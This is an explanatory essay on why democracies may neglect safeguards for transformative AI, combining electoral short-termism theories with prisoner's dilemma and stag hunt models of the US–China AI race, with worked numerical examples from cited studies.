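# Democratic Short-Termism and the Prisoner's Dilemma in Governing Transformative Technologies

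## The two problems and the concepts they use

Many political scientists think elected governments tend to favour policies that bring benefits sooner over policies that bring them later, a tendency called democratic short-termism. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Writers on transformative technologies use both ideas to explain why states might neglect safeguards. A transformative technology is one that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main candidate today, and writers usually compare it to nuclear and biological technology.

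The argument starts from the drawbacks and benefits of a single safeguard. Suppose a government requires AI companies to test new systems for dangerous abilities and to hold back any that fail. The country immediately faces slower growth, loses jobs to other countries, and perhaps gives up some months of its technological lead. The benefit is that a disaster is prevented, but voters rarely give a minister credit for that. If the disaster would have come in ten years, another government may well be in office by then, and people in countries that gave up nothing for the safeguard will have escaped the disaster too.

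### The electoral claim and the rivalry claim

The electoral claim is that voters feel the costs of a safeguard before the next election and the benefits after it, or never. Elections therefore shorten a government's policy horizon, meaning how far ahead consequences can lie and still influence its decisions. MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen (2025) write in *Democratic Institutions and Future Generations* that a member of parliament who wants to keep the seat attends to present-day electors ahead of posterity "because only the former can make it to the voting booth". They add that the bias does not affect all democracies equally.

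The rivalry claim concerns what other countries gain when a government slows its own companies. That government bears the whole loss but receives only part of the safety. It may also give a rival the first-mover advantage, which is the lead a side gains by developing a technology first. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made the claim on 15 September 2026, when he said that there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

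Johnson spoke during a debate about racing and pacing. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety, and pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for pacing that month. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount that the heads of rival companies soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. People disagree about how much would be lost by pacing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it might slow the United States little or not at all overall, because the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

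Either claim could be true without the other. An elected government that ruled the whole world would have no rival, but it might still put off a costly safeguard until after an election. Two monarchs who each expected to reign for fifty years might still race for fear of each other, even though neither faced voters. Longer terms of office would not solve the monarchs' problem, and the world government would have no rival to sign a treaty with. The United States has both elections and a rival, so commentators easily treat the two claims as one.

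### Short-termism and reasonable caution

Political scientists call a policy that imposes burdens now for larger benefits later a policy investment. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviews research on when democracies make such investments, and describes political short-termism as putting short-term net benefits ahead of long-term ones. That description covers many sensible decisions. For example, a government may be right to postpone a railway to pay for fighting an epidemic, even though this puts the short term first.

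For this reason the philosopher Simon Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, writes of "harmful short-termism", which he divides into two kinds. In the first, people or their representatives serve their own interests badly by avoiding a small sacrifice now and so suffering a much larger loss later. He reports, for example, that Americans paid fifteen times more for work after Hurricane Katrina than preparation would have cost. In the second, one generation violates its obligations to later generations. Identifying this second kind requires a theory of what those obligations are, and theories differ. Someone who thinks that each generation owes its successors only a sufficient standard of living will excuse policies that an egalitarian condemns.

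Short-termism can be defined without choosing among those theories, as giving later consequences less weight than the decision-maker's own public would endorse on reflection. The public's reflective view includes whatever people think they owe to their descendants. This definition is hard to apply because researchers cannot observe reflective judgements directly and have to infer them from surveys, deliberative forums or regret after the event.

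Under this definition, officials can reject a safeguard out of caution without being short-termist. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion today and might avert a $1 trillion disaster ten years from now. If officials think it lowers the chance of the disaster by half a percentage point, the expected benefit is $5 billion, and they have a good reason to refuse. If they think it lowers the chance by two points, the expected benefit is $20 billion, and a refusal needs some other explanation, perhaps that they care little about anything beyond the next election. An outside observer sees the same refusal whether caution lowered the officials' estimate of the benefit or short-termism led them to give little weight to the benefit they estimated.

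Research on voters contains the same ambiguity. According to Ogami, Dennis Thompson attributes voters' reluctance to a natural human preference for the immediate, while Jonathan Boston and Graham Smith put more weight on uncertainty, since voters may doubt that a policy will work or that the government will keep its promises. Broken promises are also hard to fit under the definition. A perfectly patient government may decline to pay for a safeguard because it expects its successor to repeal it. Nobody in this example undervalues the future, but the prospect of an election still shortens the government's planning horizon.

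### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The rivalry claim is usually presented as a prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits Albert Tucker with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In the version below, the players are two rival states, A and B. Each chooses to pace or to race without knowing what the other has chosen. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

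| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In standard terms, a state that races while the other paces gets the *temptation* (5), and the state that paces gets the *sucker's payoff* (0). Each state gets the *reward* (3) if both pace and the *punishment* (1) if both race. Any four payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation is the largest, followed by the reward, the punishment, and the sucker's payoff.

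If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that serves a player best whatever the other does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

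The players can reason this way without malice or misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs. Even if A were certain that B would pace, A would still gain by racing, because it would get 5 instead of 3.

A's leaders might lower the temptation from 5 to 2, leaving the other three payoffs unchanged, if they came to believe that a country racing alone would still run much of the risk of disaster. If B races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 1 rather than 0. But if B paces, A now gets 3 by pacing and only 2 by racing. Racing is no longer dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both states pace and one in which both race. This game is called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Some authors call it a trust dilemma or a coordination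 game.

In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. With a temptation of 2, A does better on average by pacing if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to pace. If the temptation were 2.9, just short of the reward, the game would still be a stag hunt, but A would need to be about 91 percent sure that B will pace. Two governments that both want to pace may therefore still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will pace.

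The choice between the two games therefore matters for policy. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a promise achieves nothing by itself because each side gains by breaking it. Someone has to change the payoffs. If an enforcer imposed a penalty of 3 on every racing state, a lone racer would end up with 2 and two racers with −2 each, and pacing would become the dominant strategy. Sovereign states have no such enforcer, so they have to find penalties they can impose on one another or ways to reduce the winner's prize. In a stag hunt, the payoffs can stay as they are, but each side needs assurance, a good reason to believe that the other is pacing. Inspections might provide it even without penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections could reveal that a state was racing but would not deter it unless a penalty followed.

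Scholars disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that the same race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how the gains from being first compare with the risks that both countries share. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma and argue for revised payoffs that turn it into a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis had already analysed the arming of rival states as both games. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore make the more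 basic objection that a true prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of the problem of cooperation, because it leaves rational players with no solution to find.

When governments choose repeatedly rather than once, their patience matters to the rivalry as well as to the electoral claim. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period counts today. At a factor of 0.9 a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives in ten years counts as 35 now; at 0.7 it counts as less than 3. The same number can also represent the chance that the two sides will meet again, since the mathematics is nearly identical. A state that expects further rounds and cares about them has a reason to pace now so that its rival keeps pacing later. Greater patience favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, which they think might also apply to the United States and China.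 Short horizons in domestic politics may therefore make restraint between rival states harder.

### Kinds of evidence

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions but not whether they are true. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume in their basic game that exactly one country develops AGI and that both countries see the risks and benefits in the same way. They acknowledge that different assumptions could change which strategy each country prefers.

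Controlled experiments can isolate a cause because researchers vary one condition and hold the rest fixed. But the players usually have little at stake, and the results depend on the payoffs the researchers chose. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 2.4 by acting unsafely against a safe opponent, 2 if both act unsafely, 1 if both act safely and 0.6 by acting safely against an unsafe opponent. Acting unsafely is the dominant strategy, as racing is in the table above. But the single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both players earn more when both act unsafely than when both act safely. The race as a whole becomes one only if the accumulated risk of losing everything is large enough. Findings from such a game apply to governments only to the extent that governments face similar stakes.

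Polls record what people say they would accept, which may differ from how they vote once they have to pay for it. Election records and comparisons between countries reflect real decisions, but countries with different electoral systems also differ in wealth, parties and much else. Ogami's review covers 28 studies from a database search and 29 more found through their citations, and the results on whether an approaching election discourages policy investment are mixed. Much of that research concerns climate, pensions and infrastructure, so applying it to AI requires further argument.

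Case histories give the closest view of decisions but are weak evidence of motives. When a politician rejects an AI safeguard and cites China, the reason may be China, the next election, pressure from industry or an honest doubt that the safeguard would work. A single refusal is consistent with all of these, so researchers need to compare cases. They can check whether governments that face the same rival act differently as an election approaches, and whether governments at the same point in the electoral cycle act differently when the rival slows down.

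## Why elections may shorten a government's horizon

Suppose a safeguard costs a country 10 this year and saves it 30 in six years. If the country uses a discount factor of 0.97 a year, the saving is worth about 25 today, so the safeguard brings society a net gain of about 15.

The government that has to pay faces two elections before the sixth year and has a 50 percent chance of winning each, so it has a 25 percent chance of still being in office when the saving arrives. If it counts only savings that arrive while it governs, the saving is worth 6.25 to it, and it loses 3.75 by acting. It behaves like a government that is sure of staying in office but has a discount factor of about 0.77. It would need a 63 percent chance of winning each election to break even.

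This calculation assumes that the safeguard is certain to work, that later governments keep it, and that the result of one election does not affect the next. It also assumes that the government bears the whole cost and that paying it does not change the government's chances of winning. The table shows the results under other assumptions about successors.

| Who decides | Value of the saving today | Net value |
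|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 25 | +15 |
| A government that counts only savings while it is in office | 6.25 | −3.75 |
| A government that gives half weight to savings under a successor | 15.6 | +5.6 |
| A patient government that expects any successor to repeal the safeguard | 6.25 | −3.75 |

The second and fourth governments both refuse for the same amount, but the second would change its mind fairly easily. It would break even once it gave savings under a successor a fifth of the weight it gives savings during its own term.

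Economists and political scientists have described several mechanisms that could lead a real government to refuse such a safeguard. Some operate even when voters are rational or the government is patient.

### Voters who judge by recent conditions

In *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, Nordhaus (1989) restates a model he published in 1975. Voters in the model judge a government by the economy's past performance under it and do not try to predict future performance. The government cares only about winning elections, so it fights inflation early in its term and stimulates the economy as the election approaches. The country ends up with high inflation.

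Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, reduces the model to two periods with an election at the end of the second. Output rises above normal when inflation is higher than people expected, and people expect inflation to match the previous period's. Voters dislike both inflation and low output. A "forgetting rate" reduces the weight they give to the first period when they vote.

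In a simple example of how the cycle arises, each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point, and voters want output two points above normal. Their discontent in each period is the square of the shortfall from that target plus twice the inflation rate, and by election day the first period counts half as much as the second. The government minimizes discontent on election day by cutting inflation by one point in the first period and raising it by one point in the second. Output is then a point below normal early in the term and a point above normal at the election. If voters forgot nothing, the early recession would disappear, but the boom before the election would remain because the government ignores what higher inflation will do after the vote.

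If voters judge safety rules that slow growth the way they judge the economy in this model, we would expect governments to adopt such rules soon after an election and avoid them late in the term.

The main theoretical objection is that voters may see through a pre-election boom. Nordhaus accepts that they would if they had full information and good foresight, and that a government would then gain nothing by creating one. Kenneth Rogoff and Anne Sibert later showed that pre-election spending could still rise even with rational voters if a government learns how competent it is before the public does. The government spends more to look competent and hides the consequences until after the election. It could create the same impression by trimming investments that nobody will miss before the vote, which might include AI safety testing.

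The first statistical tests of Nordhaus's model gave mixed results, according to Dubois. Nordhaus thought a clear pattern was unlikely because countries' institutions differ so much and voters may learn to recognise manipulation.

### Voters who cannot see a politician's motives

Governments may spend too little on preventing disasters because voters do not notice disasters that never happened. Gailmard and Patty (2019) show in *Preventing Prevention* that the problem can arise even if voters are fully rational. In their model, politicians know their own motives, but voters do not. Voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

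Heavy spending could count against an honest politician. Suppose a fifth of politicians profit from public contracts and always spend heavily on flood defences. The others spend heavily only when engineers privately warn them of a serious risk, which happens in a quarter of terms. Half of all heavy spenders are then profiteers, compared with a fifth of the challengers who might replace them, so voters who cannot check the warnings do better by removing every heavy spender. Honest politicians who want to stay in office may then ignore warnings, which would make heavy spending an even stronger sign of profiteering.

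A minister who requires AI developers to hold a licence could face similar suspicion. Voters may not know whether the minister wants to prevent a disaster or protect an established company from smaller competitors. Real voters might not punish the minister, however, since the surveys in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* show strong support for candidates who pursue prevention.

### Costs left to a successor

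In the worked example, the government treats losing office as a misfortune it can do nothing about. But a government that expects to lose can use its remaining time to limit what its successor can do.

Alesina and Tabellini (1987), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, model two parties that alternate in office and want to spend public money on different things. A government that borrows can spend more now on what it likes, and its successor has to repay. Repayment requires higher taxes, which both parties dislike, and lower public spending. The spending cut hurts the party that borrowed only if it is back in office and choosing what to buy. A government therefore borrows more when it is less likely to win re-election or when the parties disagree more about what to fund. A planner certain of staying in charge would hold no debt in the long run.

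Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, study a conservative government that knows a higher-spending government will replace it. If the conservatives hold their views stubbornly enough, they borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in power. The debt limits what the next government spends.

The two models differ on left-wing governments. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, either party borrows more if it expects to lose. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, Pettersson Lidbom (1997) found that right-wing local governments in Sweden that were certain of defeat raised debt by 15 percent compared with those certain of staying, while left-wing governments cut it by 11 percent. He considers this consistent with Persson and Svensson's theory. The left-wing result is also evidence against the idea that governments expecting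 to lose always push costs into the future.

Alesina and Tabellini assume that each government honours the debts of the last one, but a new government can usually close an AI testing office or repeal a licensing rule. A government that expects to lose the next election can therefore pass on debt more reliably than AI safeguards.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A government can also fail to protect the future without facing any election. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government says it will not pay for flood defences there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building defences to letting the houses flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the defences.

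Suppose the residents gain 4 by living on the plain rather than elsewhere, defences cost taxpayers 10, and a flood without defences would cost the residents 15. If the residents believed the government's promise not to build defences, they would stay away, because they would expect to lose 11. If they move in anyway, the government spends 10 to prevent a loss of 15. That is its best choice by then, but society as a whole has lost 6. A law banning building on the plain from the start would have avoided this loss.

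AI developers could reason in the same way. A government might announce that it will shut down any system that fails a safety test. But by the time a widely used system fails, hospitals and banks may depend on it, and shutting it down may look worse than leaving it running for another year. Developers who foresee this have less reason to make their systems pass.

The government in Kydland and Prescott's model considers the whole future each time it decides, so they stress that the bad outcome is "not due to myopia". Elections can still make the problem worse. They note that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect of policy. A company deciding whether to invest in safety must therefore guess what both the present government and the next one will do. Worries about broken promises are one reason many countries leave interest rates to an independent central bank.

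### Organised groups that pay now

The cost of a safeguard is rarely shared evenly. In the worked example, a few companies may pay most of the cost of 10, while the saving of 30 is spread over the whole population. Those companies then have more reason to lobby than any single citizen. Ogami's review cites many studies of power companies and fossil fuel producers that tried to delay or block climate policy.

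Jacobs (2008) argues in *The Politics of When* that organised groups look further ahead than the average voter. They will accept a loss now to avoid a larger one later, but they would rather make someone else bear it. Governments are therefore most likely to invest when influential groups cannot shift the burden to others.

Jacobs compares pension reforms in the United States and Britain, which both faced rising costs as their populations aged. In 1977 the United States enacted what was then its largest peacetime tax increase, which at its height in the first four years took more than 0.4 percent of national income a year. A second reform in 1983 imposed further early costs, and officials projected that it would keep the system solvent until 2060. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government had a large majority and faced far fewer obstacles. Its 1986 reform cut future pensions deeply but postponed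 most of the pain, as the cuts to the earnings-related pension were to take full effect only in 2010.

This contrast would be hard to explain with a theory based only on elections or on the number of politicians who can block a bill. Jacobs argues that influential groups in the United States found it harder to shift the cost onto one another, so they had more reason to accept a reform that solved the problem. AI developers may find it easier to shift the burden than those groups did, because people outside the company would suffer much of the harm from an accident if the government did nothing.

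But companies do not always oppose costly rules. Ogami cites evidence that American companies are more likely to lobby for climate measures if they expect competitors to bear higher costs. A large AI developer might support mandatory testing for the same reason, and its support would make voters more suspicious of the minister who proposed the testing.

### When elected governments invest anyway

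The American pension reforms are examples of policy investment by an elected government. Jacobs, in *Governing for the Long Term*, a book published in 2011, uses the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to work out when such investments happen. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises his answer as three conditions:

- **Electoral safety:** The government is secure enough to survive losing some votes.
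- **Expected long-term returns:** Political leaders broadly agree that the policy will benefit society in the long run and is unlikely to fail.
- **Institutional capacity:** Political institutions leave well-organised groups with good reason to accept the investment instead of pushing the cost onto others.

Boston adds that investment becomes less likely if any of the conditions is missing. Expected returns may be the hardest condition for AI safeguards to meet, since specialists disagree about how large the danger is and how well tests can detect it. That disagreement would remain even if a government were safe from electoral defeat. Jacobs points out in his study of the two countries that theories about electoral pressure can explain when a government is free to act but not what it will do.

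In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill divide the causes of short-termism into epistemic, motivational and institutional. Epistemic causes are gaps in knowledge that would mislead even a well-meaning politician. They suggest, for example, that officials facing the new coronavirus may have assumed it would resemble earlier outbreaks such as SARS, instead of forecasting its effects from its own properties. Motivational causes, such as impatience or loyalty to friends and family, would make even a well-informed politician undervalue the future. Institutional causes either stop well-informed and well-meaning politicians from acting or make politicians less informed or less well-meaning. They include election incentives in this group, along with weak commitment devices, budget forecasts that cover only a few years, and the pressure of 24-hour news.

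This classification helps in choosing remedies. Better forecasts could correct a government's mistaken beliefs about AI, but they would not help much if the government expected to be out of office when the benefits came. The epistemic group includes reasonable caution as well as mistaken beliefs, since John and MacAskill call it rational to give uncertain future benefits less weight.

*Future Publics* (MacKenzie, 2013) lists another cause alongside short electoral cycles, which is that people who do not yet exist have no political power. A safe majority or a better forecast would not give them any.

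### Why democracies may look further ahead, and autocrats less far

The government in the worked example does not care what happens after it leaves office. Real parties usually outlast their leaders and hope to return to power, so they have reason to care about the country they will inherit. They also have policy goals. Nordhaus likens the view that politicians want only to win elections to the view that lawyers want only to win lawsuits, and thinks parties care about both office and results. A party that cares even modestly about results under its opponents would adopt the safeguard in the example.

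Voters may have long horizons too. Ogami reports that people with children are more willing to make sacrifices for future generations. John, in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, points out that short-termism also harms the many living citizens who have much of their lives ahead of them. A party that ignored a known danger might therefore lose votes over it at several later elections.

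These are good reasons to doubt that elections always produce short horizons, but each has limits. A reputation for foresight depends on voters connecting an outcome to a decision made years earlier, which is easier for a disaster that happened than for one that did not. Strong policy goals can also shorten a government's horizon. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, the parties care about policy and run up debt because they disagree about it.

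Autocrats do not necessarily look further ahead than elected governments, because the risk of losing power seems to matter more here than whether voters or rivals take it away. A ruler who faces a 20 percent chance of overthrow each year has a 26 percent chance of lasting six years, almost the same as the elected government in the example. A ruler who counts only savings that arrive during the reign will refuse the safeguard too. Alesina and Tabellini likewise say that their result could apply to any form of government in which different rulers may alternate. An overthrown ruler also rarely gets a second chance, whereas a defeated party can compete again. A government that feels secure may look further ahead, whether it is autocratic or elected.

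### If very capable AI arrives by 2028

The electoral argument usually assumes that the harm will come after the next election. But some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human experts at most tasks by 2027 or 2028. If they are right, serious harm could occur during current terms of office, such as the US president's, which ends in January 2029.

Suppose that the safeguard in the worked example brings its saving after two years, before any election. The saving is then worth about 28 today to both the government and society, and each gains about 18. Even if the government gave the harm only a 17 percent chance of coming at two years and an 83 percent chance of coming at six, it would break even while still counting only savings during its time in office.

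Those figures apply only if the safeguard is certain to work. If officials thought it had only a 50 percent chance of working, they would need to give the early date a 63 percent chance. Society would still gain from the safeguard at either date, by about 4 if the harm was two years away and 2.5 if it was six. With short timelines, doubt about whether a safeguard works could therefore be a bigger obstacle than the wait for its benefits.

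It would also matter more that successful prevention is invisible. After a quiet two years, voters could not easily tell whether a safeguard had worked or had never been needed. A government that did nothing and was lucky might look better than one that acted, because it would have spared voters the burden of the safeguard. But leaders who took the forecasts seriously would still have a selfish reason to act, since a disaster during their term could lose them the next election.

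Even if the technology arrived early, the other obstacles would largely remain. Companies would still pay now, and a government might still hesitate to withdraw a system that people had come to rely on. A new testing agency might take more than two years to recruit experts and learn its work. Some of the harm could also come long after the technology arrived. An AI system released in 2028 might shape an economy or a military for decades, and most of those effects would come after the terms of today's officeholders had ended.

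If leaders say they expect very capable AI before their terms end and still refuse safeguards, their main reason cannot be a long wait for the safeguards' benefits.

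## When the race between nations is a prisoner's dilemma

A government that expects very capable AI before its term ends may still refuse a safeguard because it fears that a rival will press ahead. That fear can lock two countries into a race that neither wants, but only under certain conditions. Since 2013 researchers have built models to identify those conditions.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and a payoff in between if another team wins safely. The more hostile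 the teams are, the closer that last payoff is to 0.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If they are completely hostile, the laggard loses nothing by cutting its care almost to zero to overtake. The leader must keep its own care down to 0.3 to be sure of winning, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If they are half as hostile, so that a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5 to the loser, the leader can raise its care to 0.6. The laggard then expects 0.3 from letting the leader win. To overtake, it would have to cut its own care below 0.3, and it would do no better. The chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

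*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that extra teams and information about one another's abilities can add to the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states instead of teams, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

These models predict how careful each competitor will be. Other researchers have reduced the choice to racing or pacing, which makes it easier to see when an agreement between two countries would hold.

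### The RAND model

The model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND uses four quantities:

- *A* is what a country gains by developing AGI first.
- *B* is what the other country gains by adopting AGI afterwards.
- *c* is the expected cost to each country if either of them races, through misuse, loss of control or war.
- *x* is the chance that a pacing country still finishes first against a racing one, which is less than one-half.

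If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If both pace, each expects 60, the average of 100 and 20. A country that races alone has a 70 percent chance of getting 100 and a 30 percent chance of getting 20, so it expects 76 minus *c*. The table shows one country's expected payoffs for two values of *c*.

| | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
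|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival paces | 76 − *c* | 66 | 56 |
| Both pace | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 60 − *c* | 50 | 40 |
| It paces and the rival races | 44 − *c* | 34 | 24 |

A country that races against a pacing rival raises its expected prize by 16 but takes on the cost *c*. The general formula for this gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which here is 0.2 × 80. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than *c*. If *c* is 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both paced. If *c* is 20, a country does better by pacing when its rival paces, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

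Because *c* is an expected cost, a small change in beliefs can change which game the countries are playing. If a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 500 on this scale, *c* is 10 when racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and 20 when racing raises it by 4.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes. If the rival races, both countries bear *c* anyway, and the other country gains 16 by racing too, at no extra risk. But when *c* is larger, a country needs less trust in its rival to choose pacing. In this example, a country does better by pacing if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace is above 16 divided by *c*, which is 80 percent when *c* is 20 and 20 percent when *c* is 80.

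Governments could also make racing less rewarding. If the countries agreed in advance to share enough of the benefits to raise *B* from 20 to 60, a country that raced alone would improve its expected prize by only 8. The game would then be a stag hunt even with *c* at 10.

### Choosing again each round

Countries can revise their AI policies every year, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. Each round has a probability *p* of passing without AGI. Until AGI arrives and the game ends, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress.

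If both countries knew which round would be the last, cooperation would break down. Neither would have a reason to pace in the last round, so neither could be rewarded for pacing in the round before, and so on back to the start. If they don't know when the last round will come, the threat of racing in later rounds can give each country a reason to pace now. Under the strategy that Abraham and colleagues examine, both countries pace until one of them races, and from then on both race until AGI arrives.

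For simplicity, assume that ordinary returns are the same whatever the countries choose. A country that breaks the agreement gets a one-round head start, so it gains the 16 only if AGI arrives in that round. But it also starts a race that will bring the cost *c* whenever AGI arrives. The countries can therefore keep pacing if *c* is greater than 16 × (1 − *p*), where 1 − *p* is the chance of AGI in each round. With *c* at 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but in the repeated game the countries can keep pacing as long as that chance is below 62.5 percent.

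Cooperation gets harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in each round, because a nation that cheats is more likely to win before its rival can respond. Slow detection has the same effect. If AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year and the rival takes three years to notice a breach, there is a 66 percent chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds. The head start is then worth 10.5, and the agreement fails.

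Pacing is easier to sustain if two countries earn more from everyday AI when both pace than when both race, and harder if a country racing alone makes large profits before AGI arrives.

### How likely doom must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 online post by a philosophy teacher, distinguishes the two games by the probability of doom. Doom means that a superintelligence escapes human control, with extinction as a likely result. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, both suffer doom with probability *d* and get *D*, a large negative number. Otherwise the builder gets *W* for winning and the other side gets *L* for losing. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

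Suppose the rival is pausing. A side that also pauses gets 0. A side that builds expects (1 − *d*)*W* − *d*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss from doom. Pausing is better if *d*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *d*)*W*. Adding *dW* to both sides gives *d*(*W* + |*D*|) > *W*, so mutual pausing is stable when

*d* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more.

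The payoff from losing does not appear in the formula, because a side cannot lose to a rival that is pausing. Fear of defeat therefore cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it affects how much trust a pause requires. Suppose winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9, and the probability of doom is 20 percent. If losing is worth −1, a side should pause when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will, but if losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71 percent sure. A government that greatly fears domination might therefore reasonably race even though a mutual pause would be stable.

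### When one country is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead of the other. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause to make its work as safe as possible. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both countries an amount *C*. They find four possible "worlds":

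| World | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

The prisoner's dilemma is one case of Preemption. Suppose two countries are equal, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The paper's formulas then give Preemption if *C* is below about 1.6, Trust if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. If the loser instead got 30 percent of the value of a safe victory, the boundary between Preemption and Trust would fall to about 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty would lower that boundary by about as much, because neither country could be confident of winning a sprint.

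Subversion appears when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries choose the same policy, and *C* is 2. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing. The laggard's expected payoff then rises from 0.12 to 0.21, despite the risk of catastrophe. The leader keeps pausing because its expected payoff is 0.51 if it does and 0.45 if it races too. The chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

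Reassuring the laggard would not help here, because it already believes that the leader will pause and races for that reason. The leader would have to make racing less attractive, either by penalizing it or by sharing the benefits. In this example, the laggard would also pause if losing safely were worth at least 35 percent of winning.

The United States may be in the leader's position, given the large advantage in computing power that Parrack describes. The laggard's behaviour also fits the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where players who trailed were more likely to act unsafely. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up.

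A leader cannot pause alone for very long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative scenario in which the leader is six months ahead. At first the follower makes about four-fifths of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries. It has less to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Some domestic safety rules could even raise global risk, because they slow the leader late in development and let the follower catch up when both have very powerful systems.

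A "pause" means different things in these models, which affects how easily it holds. With a 15 percent risk, the formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a pause stable only if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In Roussel and colleagues' model, 1.6 times as bad is enough for equal countries. The threshold is lower mainly because two countries that pause in their model still finish the race safely, each with an even chance of winning, while in the post they get nothing. A temporary pause that leads to safe superintelligence should therefore be easier to sustain than a permanent ban.

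### Why a race may not be worth winning

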